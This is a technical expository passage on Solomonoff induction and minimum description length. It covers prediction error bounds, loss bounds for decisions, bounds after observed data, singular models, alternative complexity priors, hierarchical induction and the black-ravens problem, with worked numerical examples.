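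The true generator may be complex even when every part of it matters, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists this among the historical reasons for scepticism about Solomonoff induction. The paper pairs the bound in K(μ) with one that compares the universal predictor with a rival predictor. On any sequence, the universal predictor's regret relative to the rival is limited by how much information the rival contains about the data. The universal predictor therefore does nearly as well on the films as any simple forecasting rule, however complex their source, but the bound doesn't establish whether simple rules predict films well.

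### Other measures of loss

The proof works for any measure of error that never exceeds the one-step relative entropy. One such measure is the squared difference between forecast and true probability, summed over the possible symbols, so its expected total is also at most K(μ) ln 2. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem was a bound on squared error. In a binary sequence, the forecasts for 0 and 1 are off by the same amount, so the squared error in the probability of a 1 is half the sum. When K(μ) = 20, the expected total of that error is at most about 6.9.

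Plain absolute differences don't qualify. The total absolute difference at step t can be as large as √(2d_t), and a sum of square roots may be infinite even if the original sum is finite. (The numbers 1/t² have a finite sum, but their square roots 1/t do not.)

People usually need forecasts in order to act on them. Suppose each action brings a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next symbol, and that the actions don't influence the data. An informed decision-maker, who knows μ, always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Another does the same using ξ. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves that if the informed decision-maker has an expected total loss of L, the other has at most

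L + D + √(4LD + D²), where D ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

For a generator with K(μ) = 20, this gives the following limits.

| Loss when μ is known | Largest possible excess | Excess as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | (none) |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 7,460 | 0.75% |

The excess grows only with the square root of L, so the ratio of the two losses tends to 1 as L grows. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that bounds of this form are tight, meaning that no better bound holds for some classes, weights and generators.

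A betting game from *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows how noise slows learning, even when the generator is simple. A dealer has two dice. One has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. Before each throw the dealer chooses a die by a deterministic rule that the player doesn't know. The player stakes $3 on a colour and receives $5 for a correct guess. Anyone who knows the rule can bet on the likelier colour, win two times in three, and gain 33 cents per round on average. (Betting on each colour with its true probability, instead of always choosing the likelier one, loses 22 cents per round.)

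Hutter calculates that a player who uses the mixture can expect to be in profit after about 330 ln 2 · K(μ) rounds, ignoring a constant. For a 20-bit generator, that is about 4,600 rounds, though this is an upper bound and the true number may be lower. Twenty noiseless bits could have identified the rule, but the game takes longer because each throw reveals little about which die the dealer chose and the average profit per round is small compared with the stake.

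All these guarantees are for the exact mixture ξ and may not hold for a close approximation. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected log loss on data drawn from ξ is at most η bits worse than that of ξ. Its total squared error can be of order K(μ) + η·2^K(μ), and infinitely many generators μ attain this order. With K(μ) = 20 and η = 0.001, the second term is about 1,000. A 20-bit generator has only about a millionth of the mixture's weight, so the approximation can predict its data very badly with almost no effect on the average loss.

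### Errors after some data have arrived

Someone who already has a long record cares only about the errors still to come. The record x contains information about μ, so it is natural to replace K(μ) by K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of μ when it receives x as an extra input. Chernov and colleagues prove that this is correct except for one extra term. After the first l symbols, x, the expected sum of all future errors is at most

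(K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2, plus a constant.

The improvement can be very large. Suppose each "symbol" is a whole picture of 512 × 512 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, and the generator repeats one random-looking picture forever. K(μ) is then about 6.3 million bits, so the original theorem only bounds the total error by 4.4 million, although any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. The new bound on the remaining error is small after a single picture x, because K(μ|x) and K(1) are both small constants. K(μ|x) is small because "repeat x forever" fully describes the generator once x is available.

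The proof applies dominance to a hybrid distribution. For a given l, the hybrid agrees with M on the first l symbols, x, and then averages the generators with weights 2^−K(ν|x). An algorithm given l can approximate the hybrid from below, so M gives every string at least 2^−K(l) times the hybrid's probability, up to a constant factor. The hybrid gives x followed by y a probability of at least M(x) · 2^−K(μ|x) · μ(y|x). Dividing by M(x) shows that, up to a constant factor, M(y|x) is at least 2^−(K(μ|x)+K(l)) times μ(y|x). The rest of the proof is as before.

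A generator μ that prints l zeros and then ones forever shows why some correction like the term K(l) is necessary. After l zeros, K(μ|x) is only a constant, because a program can find l by counting the symbols in x. But M gives the next symbol, a 1, a probability of only about 2^−K(l), and so loses about K(l) bits. The length of x determines the generator only if one already knows that the change comes at the next symbol.

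Prediction error can also be large after an unusual past. If a fair coin lands on 0 a thousand times in a row, M gives another 0 a probability close to 1, although the true probability is 1/2. The relative entropy at the next toss is then about half of K(1,000) bits, and after longer runs it can exceed any fixed limit, including K(μ). The original theorem still holds because it averages over all possible pasts, and a run of 1,000 zeros has a probability of only 2^−1000.

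Chernov and colleagues therefore give a second bound, which replaces K(l) with the complexity of the randomness deficiency, which is log₂(M(x)/μ(x)) rounded up to a whole number. The deficiency measures how atypical x is of μ, so it is small for typical data and nearly 1,000 for the run of zeros. The bound also uses a stricter form of K(μ|x), in which the program must give the same answer however x continues, so it can't use the length of x. For typical data, this bound doesn't grow with l.

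The two bounds differ for a generator that repeats a block of n zeros followed by a 1. Ignoring constants, the first bound after one block is K(n), which is nearly 30 bits for a typical n of around a million. The second is K(K(n)), the number of bits needed to describe the value of K(n), which is about 10. A forecaster can't use either bound to calculate how many errors to expect, because K(μ|x) depends on the unknown μ and is incomputable.

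### Generators with unknown real parameters

K(μ) is finite only if μ has a finite description. A coin whose bias is an arbitrary real number usually has no such description, because no program computes all the digits of the bias. Such a generator lies outside the class, but the method still gives a useful bound on prediction error for families with a fixed number of parameters.

Take a family with d real parameters and average its members over a smooth prior density, as Laplace did with coins. After n observations, the data determine each parameter to an accuracy of about 1/√n. All parameter values within that distance of the true ones predict the data about equally well, and together they hold a share of the prior proportional to n^(−d/2). If we use this share in the dominance argument in place of w(μ), the relative entropy comes out as

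(d/2) ln n, plus terms that do not grow with n.

Predicting without knowing a model's d parameters adds about (d/2) log₂ n bits to the total log loss over n observations. This comes to about 10 bits for a million tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and about 1,000 bits for a million observations from a model with 100 parameters. Hutter states the precise version, which requires some regularity conditions on the model family.

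The average over the family is usually a computable distribution with a short description, and M dominates it. M therefore satisfies the same bound plus the complexity of the family's description, even if the true parameters are uncomputable. The total error is no longer finite, but the error per observation still tends to zero.

If the parameters are computable, both this logarithmic bound and the one in K(μ) hold, and the smaller one is the relevant limit. A coin with bias 1/3 has a short description, so the limit soon stops growing with n. If the bias has 50 random binary digits, (1/2) log₂ n doesn't reach 50 bits until n = 2^100, so the logarithmic bound is smaller for any realistic amount of data.

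### Singular models and the learning coefficient

The figure d/2 is correct for regular models, in which any small change in the parameters changes the distribution and worsens the fit in proportion to the square of the change. In singular models, which include most neural networks, curves or surfaces of parameter values can give the same distribution. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ab, where a and b lie between −1/2 and 1/2. If the true coin is fair, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 gives the true distribution.

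The learning coefficient λ measures how much of the parameter space is nearly right. The parameter values whose distributions have a relative entropy of less than ε from the true one form a region, and its share of the prior falls roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that in a regular model this region is an ellipsoid whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. In a singular model the region stretches along the curves of equally good parameters, so it shrinks more slowly and λ is smaller. For the coin above, the region is a cross-shaped band around the two axes and λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

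After n observations, parameters within a relative entropy of about 1/n of the truth still fit the data well. Their share of the prior is about n^(−λ), so the dominance argument gives a cumulative prediction error of λ log n. Sumio Watanabe proved a precise form of this for the Bayesian average over a singular model. His result includes a smaller correction, −(m−1) log log n, where the multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 2 for the coin with bias 1/2 + ab and 1 for regular models.

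Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, extend the result to M. For n independent observations, they prove that

−log M(data) ≤ (log loss of the best parameter value) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term.

The difficulty is that M is a sum over programs, whereas the Bayesian average is an integral over a continuum of parameters. A fixed grid of parameter values approximates the integral, but longer data need a finer grid, and using a new program for each grid would lengthen the description as n grows. Troiani and Murfet construct a single machine that works for every n. It starts with a box containing all the parameter values. It repeatedly halves the box along each axis and uses random input bits to choose one of the smaller boxes, with probability proportional to that box's prior probability. It draws each observation from the distribution whose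 parameters lie at the centre of the current box.

The boxes shrink fast enough that at step t, replacing the centre with any other point in the box changes the log probability by at most 1/t². These changes add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, so the machine's distribution stays within a factor of 5.2 of the Bayesian average. The universal machine can simulate this machine using a header of fixed length, so M dominates its distribution. The proof requires the model to give every possible outcome at least some fixed positive probability, which excludes deterministic generators.

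The result is only an upper bound because dominance gives only a lower bound on M, and other programs in the sum may contribute much more to M than this machine does. For example, when the coin with bias 1/2 + ab is in fact fair, the bound allows an excess loss that grows with log n, with a leading term of about 10 bits after a million tosses. But M also contains the short program that simulates a fair coin, and this program alone keeps the excess below a constant however many tosses there are.

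## Would a different penalty on complexity predict better?

A mixture that gives a generator ν the weight w(ν) has a total log loss at most −log₂ w(ν) bits greater than ν's on the same data, so a larger weight gives a better guarantee. But the weights can sum to at most 1, so raising one eventually means lowering others. The standard prior halves the weight for each extra bit of description. A steeper penalty would favour simple generators more strongly, and a flatter one would be meant to leave more weight for complex generators.

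### Steeper and flatter penalties

Suppose the weights are proportional to 2^−λK(ν), where λ sets the steepness and λ = 1 is the standard choice. With λ = 2, the sum of the weights is finite, but the guarantee for a generator of complexity K worsens from K bits to about 2K. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 improves this only by a constant. For a list with exactly one generator of each complexity 1, 2, 3 and so on, the standard weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … give guarantees of 1, 2 and 3 bits for the first three generators. Squaring and rescaling the weights gives 3/4, 3/16, 3/64, …, and the guarantees become about 0.4, 2.4 and 4.4 bits. The steeper penalty improves the guarantee by about 0.6 bits for the simplest generator and worsens it for all the others, by an amount that grows with complexity.

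For λ below 1, the sum over all generators is infinite. Hutter gives the bound K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, plus a constant, for the complexity of the number n. With λ = 1/2, the n-th generator on the list therefore has a weight of at least c/(√n · log₂ n) for some constant c > 0. These terms add up to infinity, and no rescaling can make the sum finite. *A Generalization of Chaitin's Halting Probability Ω and Halting Self-Similar Sets* proves that the threshold is also λ = 1 if we sum over all programs that halt instead of the objects they describe.

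A flatter penalty is possible if we limit the list of generators, for example to those of up to 100 bits. There are roughly 2^k generators of complexity k, so with λ = 1/2 the weights add up to about 2^50, and rescaling them adds 50 bits to each generator's penalty. The table compares the resulting guarantees, in bits, ignoring smaller terms.

| Complexity of the generator | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 1/2, cut off at 100 bits | Equal weights, cut off at 100 bits |
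|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | none | none |

The flatter penalties never predict better than λ = 1, even on the most complex generators they allow. There are so many of these generators that spreading the prior probability more evenly hardly adds to the share of any one of them.

The λ = 2 column often overstates the loss from the steeper penalty. If the list contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure, it also contains the standard mixture ξ. If ξ has a 50-bit description, the steeper mixture gives it a weight of about 2^−100 and so loses at most about 100 bits relative to ξ. On data from a 1,000-bit generator, the steeper mixture's regret is then at most about 1,100 bits, not 2,000. This bound requires averaging over the models rather than choosing one, and the list must include its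 own mixture. On a list of deterministic sequences, each appearing once, the total loss on a sequence tends to exactly −log₂ of its weight, so the doubled penalty applies in full.

### Why no rival prior gains much

The family 2^−λK is only one way to vary the weights. Hutter's optimality result covers every prior w′ that an algorithm can approximate from below. Write K(w′) for the length of the shortest program that does this. Then, for every generator μ on the list,

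K(μ) ≤ −log₂ w′(μ) + K(w′) + a constant.

The proof reuses the construction behind the coding theorem.

1. Take the K(w′)-bit program that approximates the weights of w′ from below, and run it.
2. Use its rising estimates to assign codewords, as in the coding theorem. The weights add up to at most 1, so each generator μ gets a codeword of at most −log₂ w′(μ) + 4 bits.
3. Write down a fixed decoding program, then the K(w′)-bit program, then the codeword for μ. Together they form a program that outputs the description of μ, so K(μ) is no greater than their total length.

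Rearranging the inequality shows that the rival's guarantee for μ is better than K(μ) by at most K(w′) bits, plus a constant. A prior can still do far better on a chosen generator. For example, it could put half its weight on a single 1,000-bit generator and guarantee a regret of at most 1 bit there, but a program for that prior has to contain almost all of the 1,000 bits.

The theorem also shows that we can barely lower the standard penalty. Lowering it from K to K − log₂ K would save a 1,000-bit generator about 10 bits and give weights of K·2^−K. An algorithm can approximate these weights from below, so if their sum were finite, we could rescale them into a prior that exceeds 2^−K by a factor that grows without limit. The theorem rules this out, so the sum must be infinite. *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (2008) proves the general result that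 every universal probability has infinite entropy. A generator drawn at random from the standard prior therefore has infinite complexity on average, even though every individual generator has finite complexity.

Weights that an algorithm can compute exactly are more convenient, but they always give some simple generators a much weaker guarantee than the standard weights do. The weights 1/(i(i+1)) give generator number 2^1000 a guarantee of about 2,000 bits, compared with perhaps a few dozen under the standard weights, because 2^1000 is easy to describe. Every computable prior has this problem. A short program can search the list for the first generator whose weight is below 2^−1000, and that generator is simple because a short program can find it. The search wouldn't work with weights known only from below, because it could never confirm that a weight was small. In *A Technical Introduction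 to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang gives this weakness of computable weights as the reason for measuring K on a separate machine instead of using the lengths of the binary numerals.

The theorem gives only limited support for 2^−K. Hutter asks whether another choice could lead to better bounds and answers "essentially no", but he compares 2^−K only with "reasonable" priors, meaning those that a program of modest length can approximate. This restriction already assumes a preference for simplicity, applied to priors instead of generators, so the theorem doesn't show that someone who holds a complicated prior for good reasons should abandon it. The theorem also doesn't cover P, the prior that counts all the headers for a generator, since probably no algorithm can approximate P from below.

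### Errors that every prior must make

The earlier count of mistakes on sequences of arbitrary bits followed by endless zeros extends to log loss, and shows that under any prior the loss is at least about K(μ) for most generators. With 1,000 arbitrary bits there are 2^1000 such sequences, nearly all with a complexity close to 1,000 bits. A predictor's probabilities for the 2^1000 possible beginnings add up to at most 1, so at most 2^990 of them can receive a probability of 2^−990 or more. The predictor therefore loses more than 990 bits on all but at most one in 1,024 of the sequences. If it has to guess each bit outright, it makes at least 400 mistakes on all but fewer than one in a billion of them. The argument also applies to uncomputable predictors.

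Equal weights are the extreme case of a flat penalty, and they can prevent learning altogether, even on a finite list. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates this with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. After we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, 19^16 functions still fit, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one in 19 of them. If all functions start with equal weight, the prediction for f(0) is therefore still uniform after the three observations.

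Most people would guess f(x) = x and predict f(0) = 0. The cubic x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the data equally well but predicts f(0) = 9. Considering only a small class of functions doesn't settle which to choose, because the 361 straight lines include f(x) = x, and the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b include the cubic. Any reason for choosing the straight lines has to come from outside the data. A complexity penalty gives one, but it is still an assumption. Sterkenburg describes this as the established Bayesian view that every prior suits some circumstances and fails in others.

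### What it is worth to know the candidates

In practice a forecaster often knows something about the source. Suppose the true generator is one of 1,024 known candidates, such as the sequences that repeat a fixed block of ten bits forever. Let w′ be the prior that gives each candidate equal weight, and suppose a 30-bit program specifies it. A forecaster who uses w′ has a regret of at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. By the optimality theorem, every candidate has a complexity of at most 30 + 10 = 40 bits, plus a constant, so a forecaster who uses the universal prior has a regret of at most about 40 bits.

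The 30-bit difference comes from not knowing the list. A forecaster incurs it only once, so it hardly matters over a million observations, but it could ruin the first fifty predictions. The universal prior can also do better than equal weights. The block 0000000000 yields "zeros forever", which may have a description of only 5 bits, but equal weights still assign it 10.

The penalty under the universal prior is far larger if the list has no short description. If the candidates are 1,024 unrelated generators of 10,000 bits each, knowing the list still reduces the penalty to 10 bits, but under the universal prior it may be 10,000. Hutter proposes writing the background knowledge y on an extra input tape and using the weights 2^−K(ν|y). With the list as y, a program only has to specify which candidate to use, so the penalty falls back to about 10 bits plus a constant. Irrelevant background knowledge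 adds at most a constant to the penalty, because a program can ignore it.

### Many sequences from one source

Now suppose there are 100 sequences, each from a candidate picked at random from the 30-bit list. A predictor that restarts from the universal prior for each sequence may lose 40 bits per sequence, or 4,000 in total. A predictor that is given the list loses at most 10 bits per sequence, or 1,000 in total. A predictor that could learn the list from the early sequences should lose close to 1,000 bits.

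Young's Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction, published in August 2026, is an ideal method for this kind of learning. It places a prior over priors, called a hyperprior, which gives a weight H(U) to each universal machine U. Each machine has its own universal distribution, M_U. The probability of a whole dataset x₁, …, xₙ is

sum over all U of H(U) · M_U(x₁) · M_U(x₂) · … · M_U(xₙ).

Each new sequence multiplies the weight of U by the probability U assigned to that sequence. The next prediction therefore depends most on the machines that assigned high probability to the earlier sequences. The order of the sequences does not matter, because the probabilities are multiplied.

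The form of the sum comes from de Finetti's theorem. If the probability of an endless series of observations doesn't depend on their order, then the series behaves as if someone had first picked a source at random and then drawn every observation independently from it. (Young assumes that the resulting mixture is also semicomputable, which mathematicians have so far established only for sequences of real numbers.)

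Dominance again gives the error bound. If the hyperprior gives the source weight 2^−30, the total excess loss relative to the source is at most 30 bits, regardless of the number of sequences. For the 100 sequences above, the total loss is at most 1,000 + 30 = 1,030 bits.

This bound requires the source to have a positive weight in the hyperprior, and most sources aren't universal machines. In a footnote, Young proposes using a universal machine that can imitate the source, and counting the length of the header once. That is correct for a single sequence. With several, the machine reads fresh random input for each one, and that input has to start with the header every time, so the header's length counts for every sequence. If the source always prints zeros, for example, the total excess grows without limit because every universal machine gives some probability to other outputs. The average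 excess per sequence still tends to zero, because some universal machines behave like the source almost all the time. Giving weight to all machines, universal or not, restores the fixed bound.

Young proves that adding these machines doesn't enlarge the class of priors. For a single sequence, the hierarchical priors are exactly the ordinary universal mixtures. Young therefore says the method doesn't improve performance, and presents its benefit as the ability to learn from a dataset.

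However, the equivalence holds only for the first sequence. The two mixtures above agree on all data from a single sequence. One puts weight 1/2 on each of "zeros forever" and "ones forever", and the other puts weight 1/3 on each of these and on a generator that tosses a coin to choose between them. After one long sequence of zeros, the first mixture gives probability 1 to the next sequence also being zeros. The second gives this a probability of 5/6, since the source may toss the coin again. A hyperprior therefore specifies how much of the uncertainty is about the source and how much is variation within it, which its single-sequence distribution does not.

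Ordinary Solomonoff induction can also learn from a dataset if we join the sequences into one, with a marker at the end of each. Describing a process that repeatedly draws sequences from μ takes only a constant number of bits more than describing μ, so the usual error bound limits the total excess to K(μ) plus a constant. The hierarchical bound is no better. Young objects that joining can add information that the sequences don't contain, for instance if someone has sorted them. The hierarchical method avoids this by ignoring the order, but it does so even when the order is informative, as with dated records.

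Young also cites a 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which language models did better when training prevented them from reading across document boundaries. This is weak support, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could learn to ignore unrelated documents with only a small fixed amount of extra prediction error.

The hyperprior needs justification as much as any prior does. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* extends its counting argument to whole series of learning problems. If every possible series has the same weight, solving any number of earlier problems gives no information about the next one, so experience can refine a penalty on complexity but can't supply the initial one.

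### Are all ravens black?

Hutter compares Laplace's uniform density with a prior that gives exact laws a positive weight. His test case is a standard problem in the philosophy of science, how observing black ravens can confirm that all ravens are black. If each raven is treated as a coin toss that shows "black" with an unknown probability θ, then "all ravens are black" means θ = 1. The uniform density gives θ = 1 zero weight, and the weight stays zero however many black ravens appear.

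The alternative prior puts half its weight on θ = 1 and spreads the other half uniformly. The table gives Hutter's formulas for both priors after n ravens, all black.

| Prediction | Uniform density | Half the weight on θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The next raven is not black | 1/(n+2) | 1/(n+2)² |
| The next k ravens are all black | (n+1)/(n+k+1) | (n+1)(n+k+2) / ((n+2)(n+k+1)) |
| Every future raven is black | 0 | (n+1)/(n+2) |

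After 1,000 black ravens, the uniform density gives a probability of 1 in 1,002 that the next one is not black, and the other prior gives about 1 in a million. The other prior also gives a probability of 99.9% that no exception will ever appear. The zero in the table rises only slightly if the number of ravens is large but finite. If there are a million in all and we have seen 1,000, the uniform density gives a probability of only 0.1% that all of them are black.

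The extra weight on θ = 1 risks a small loss and can prevent a much larger one. If a white raven turns up, θ = 1 is ruled out and the predictions become those of the uniform density, with a total loss exactly 1 bit higher than if the uniform density had been used from the start. If all 1,000 ravens are black, the uniform density loses about 10 bits, and the prior with extra weight on θ = 1 loses just under 1.

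A defender of the uniform density could give up exact laws and ask only whether nearly all ravens are black. After 1,000 black ravens, the uniform density gives a 99.996% probability that θ is at least 0.99. Hutter calls this approach "not unreasonable" but finds it unattractive. It would be enough for many practical purposes, but it never lets us treat a law as exact.

If θ = 1 should get a positive weight, so should 0, 1/2 (a fair coin) and 1/6 (one face of a die). Hutter extends the idea to every computable θ, with weight 2^−K(θ). He also applies it to theories that people think of only after they have the evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and it is unclear what prior a Bayesian should then give to the new theory. With complexity weights, the prior doesn't depend on when anyone thought of the theory. Building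 the observations into a theory makes it longer, which lowers its weight.

A uniform density also depends on how we describe the problem. If θ is uniform, √θ is not, so two statisticians who each spread their weight evenly can disagree because they chose different parameters. The choice of categories matters too. Suppose we record ravens as black, white or coloured, and spread the weight evenly over all possible proportions of the three. The first raven is then black with probability 1/3, whereas with only "black" and "not black" the probability is 1/2. Within the usual family of smooth priors, the only one that treats all categories alike under every such regrouping gives probability 1 to the next raven being black after a single black raven.

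Complexity weights largely avoid this dependence. A short program converts θ into √θ and back, so K changes by at most a constant and the weights by at most a constant factor. Merging categories also changes the weights by at most a constant factor. This factor can still matter when there are few observations.

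## What is lost by keeping only the single best program?

Predicting with a mixture requires keeping track of every generator that might have produced the data. It would be simpler to find the generator that best explains the data and predict with it alone. This is the approach taken in the minimum description length principle (MDL), and people often describe Solomonoff induction as if it worked the same way.

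Two-part MDL chooses the generator ν that minimises

K(ν) − log₂ ν(data).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the generator, and the second is the number needed to encode the data given the generator. Suppose a fair coin takes 5 bits to describe and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time takes 12. For 100 tosses with 60 heads, the totals are 5 + 100 = 105 bits and 12 + 97 = 109 bits, so MDL selects the fair coin. For 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the totals are 1,005 and 983 bits, so MDL selects the biased coin.

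Minimising this sum is the same as maximising 2^−K(ν)·ν(data), which is the contribution of ν to the universal mixture. MDL therefore keeps only the largest term of the mixture.

### Static and dynamic prediction

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguish two main ways to predict with MDL. The static version finds the best generator for the data so far and uses that generator's probabilities for the next symbol. The dynamic version appends each possible next symbol to the data, finds the best generator for each extended string, and compares the resulting weights.

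Suppose the list holds only "zeros forever" and "fair coin", each with weight 1/2, and the data are 000. The mixture gives another 0 a probability of 17/18. Static MDL selects "zeros forever" and gives another 0 a probability of 1. Dynamic MDL finds the best explanation for each possible continuation. For 0000 this is "zeros forever", with weight 1/2, and for 0001 it is the fair coin, the only explanation, with weight 1/2 · 1/16 = 1/32. Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 gives another 0 a probability of 16/17, close to the mixture's answer.

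If the next symbol is a 1, static MDL has an infinite log loss, because it assigned that symbol probability zero. Poland and Hutter therefore measure its performance by squared error, which is finite at every step.

Static MDL is nevertheless the usual choice in practice. Training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with it is roughly static MDL. The dynamic version needs a new search for every possible next symbol and, according to *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, takes almost as much computation as the full mixture.

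### An exponentially larger error bound

If the true generator μ is on the list, the predictions of dynamic and static MDL both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Poland and Hutter bound the total expected squared error by 2/w(μ) for dynamic MDL with rescaling and by 21/w(μ) for static MDL. The mixture's bound is ln(1/w(μ)). With the standard weights, 1/w(μ) is 2^K(μ), so for K(μ) = 20 the bounds are about 2 million for dynamic MDL, 22 million for static MDL and 14 for the mixture.

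*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) describes MDL as learning by elimination when every generator is deterministic. MDL follows the simplest generator that fits the data, drops it after a wrong prediction, and moves to the next. If the true generator μ is number m in order of simplicity, MDL can make m − 1 errors before reaching it. The mixture makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) errors, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ, because each error eliminates at least half the total weight of the remaining generators.

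For random generators, the factor 1/w(μ) enters the proof for dynamic MDL through the rescaling. Let ϱ(x) be the largest value of w(ν)·ν(x) over all ν. Since ϱ(x) is at least w(μ)·μ(x), the loss before rescaling exceeds that of μ by at most ln(1/w(μ)), as with the mixture. But the unscaled probabilities can add up to more than 1, because each possible next symbol may have a different best generator. The excess after x is the sum of ϱ(xa) over all symbols a, minus ϱ(x), all divided by ϱ(x). When we average over data from μ, the division contributes a factor of at most 1/w(μ). The remaining differences cancel between successive steps, leaving at most 1 in total. The total bound is therefore 1/w(μ) + ln(1/w(μ)), which is less than 2/w(μ).

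Poland and Hutter show with an example that the error can be this large. The true generator prints ones forever. The list also contains N − 1 false generators. The first prints only zeros, the second prints a single 1 and then zeros, and each later one prints one more 1 before its zeros. All N generators have weight 1/N. At each of the first N − 1 steps, exactly one of the surviving generators predicts a 0. Dynamic MDL compares the best generator that predicts a 0 with the best that predicts a 1. Their weights are equal, so it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. Its squared error is 1/2 per step, or (N − 1)/2 in total, which is about 524,000 for N = 2^20.

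The mixture also includes the other remaining generators, nearly all of which predict a 1. When k generators remain, it assigns probability 1/k to a 0, and its total squared error stays below 1.3. Static MDL can do even worse than dynamic MDL. If the weights fall very slightly along the list, with "ones forever" last, static MDL always selects the generator that is about to switch to zeros, so it gets the first N − 1 symbols wrong.

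This result depends on the equal weights. Under the weights 2^−K(ν) on an ordinary machine, "ones forever" is simpler than nearly all the alternatives and would soon have the highest posterior weight.

### Where MDL does much better

A large total error is less serious if it builds up slowly. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, study lists that contain only coins with fixed biases. Their worst case is a fair coin among 2^N − 1 false coins of equal complexity, whose biases are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. A false coin at distance d from 1/2 stays plausible for about 1/d² tosses and adds a squared error of about d² on each. Each false coin therefore adds roughly the same amount to the total, however close it is to fair. For N = 20, the total squared error in the probability of heads is at least 12,000.

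Yet the expected error at toss n is only of order K(μ)/n. The total over n tosses therefore grows like K(μ)·ln n, and would reach 12,000 only after far more tosses than anyone could observe. A forecaster could tolerate this, but not the error in the previous example, which stays at its full size for at least half a million steps.

Even the total error is small when simple false coins are not clustered near the true one. If the possible biases are the finite binary fractions, and each has a complexity of at least its number of digits, the total error is of order K(μ), as for the mixture. In Poland and Hutter's simulations, it was at most about half of K(μ). For a list of N coins with any weights, the total error is at most of order N + K(μ), which is a useful bound when there are few hypotheses. They expect these results to extend to other sources of independent, identically distributed symbols.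 They left open whether the total error is small for every computable bias under the universal weights.

MDL can also predict well without settling on the true generator. Suppose a rival coin's bias changes over time and approaches the true bias alternately from above and below. MDL may then switch between the two generators forever, but their forecasts become indistinguishable. Hutter proves that, for any countable list containing the true generator μ, the selected generator's probabilities for all events in the infinite future, such as "every remaining raven is black", converge to the true ones. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

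### Approximate minimisation

Finding the exact minimum is usually impossible, and a practical method stops at a generator that scores nearly as well. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask when this is good enough. They score each generator by

λK(ν) − log₂ ν(data),

where λ sets the penalty on complexity, and let the predictor use any generator whose score is within C bits of the minimum. If λ is at least 1, the total expected squared error is at most

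336 · λ · 2^(C/λ) · 2^K(μ).

(The 336 is 16 times the constant 21 from the static bound.)

The proof starts from the fact that the predictor can select a false generator ν only if the ratio ν(x)/μ(x) is at least c = 2^−C · (w(μ)/w(ν))^λ. On data from μ, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Li and colleagues show that the expected total error from using ν whenever the ratio is at least c is at most 42/c. For λ = 1, summing this bound over all ν gives at most 42 · 2^C/w(μ), because the weights add up to at most 1. Larger values of λ need a second estimate, which yields the factor 2^(C/λ).

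A simple kind of false generator shows where that factor comes from. Let ν match μ except at one step, where its forecast is wrong. Before that step, ν fits the data exactly as well as μ, so the predictor can select ν only if K(ν) is at most K(μ) + C/λ. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^(K(μ)+C/λ) generators have descriptions that short, so these errors must eventually stop.

Li and colleagues also construct examples, for every λ ≥ 1 and every C, whose error matches the bound up to a constant factor. A heavier penalty can therefore reduce the error caused by an inexact search. With C = 10, the factor λ · 2^(C/λ) is 1,024 at λ = 1 and about 19 at λ = 7.

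When λ is below 1, the guarantee fails because the penalty for memorising the data is too small. Take 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and suppose that a program that stores them all takes 1,020 bits. At λ = 1, the fair-coin program scores 1,005 and the memorising program scores 1,020, so the fair-coin program is chosen for its lower score. At λ = 1/2, the fair-coin program scores 2.5 + 1,000 = 1,002.5, but the memorising program scores only 510, because its length counts half and it needs no extra bits for the data. The memorising program must print something after the stored tosses, so it may predict the next toss with certainty. The true probability is 1/2, so the squared error is 1/2. If the predictor chooses a new program of this kind after every toss, the total error is infinite.

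The theorem shows only that the rule permits such choices. A program that stores the tosses and then imitates a fair coin would score almost as well and predict correctly, but the score does not favour it.

A slack proportional to the score is unsafe for every λ. Suppose the predictor may use any generator that scores within 1% of the minimum. For n tosses of a fair coin, the minimum is about n bits when λ is at least 1, so the slack is about n/100 bits. Encoding the same data with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time takes about 1.007 bits per toss. Once n is large enough for the slack to also cover the penalty for describing this biased coin, the predictor may use it forever, with a squared error of 0.005 at every toss. For λ below 1, the memorising programs become acceptable instead.

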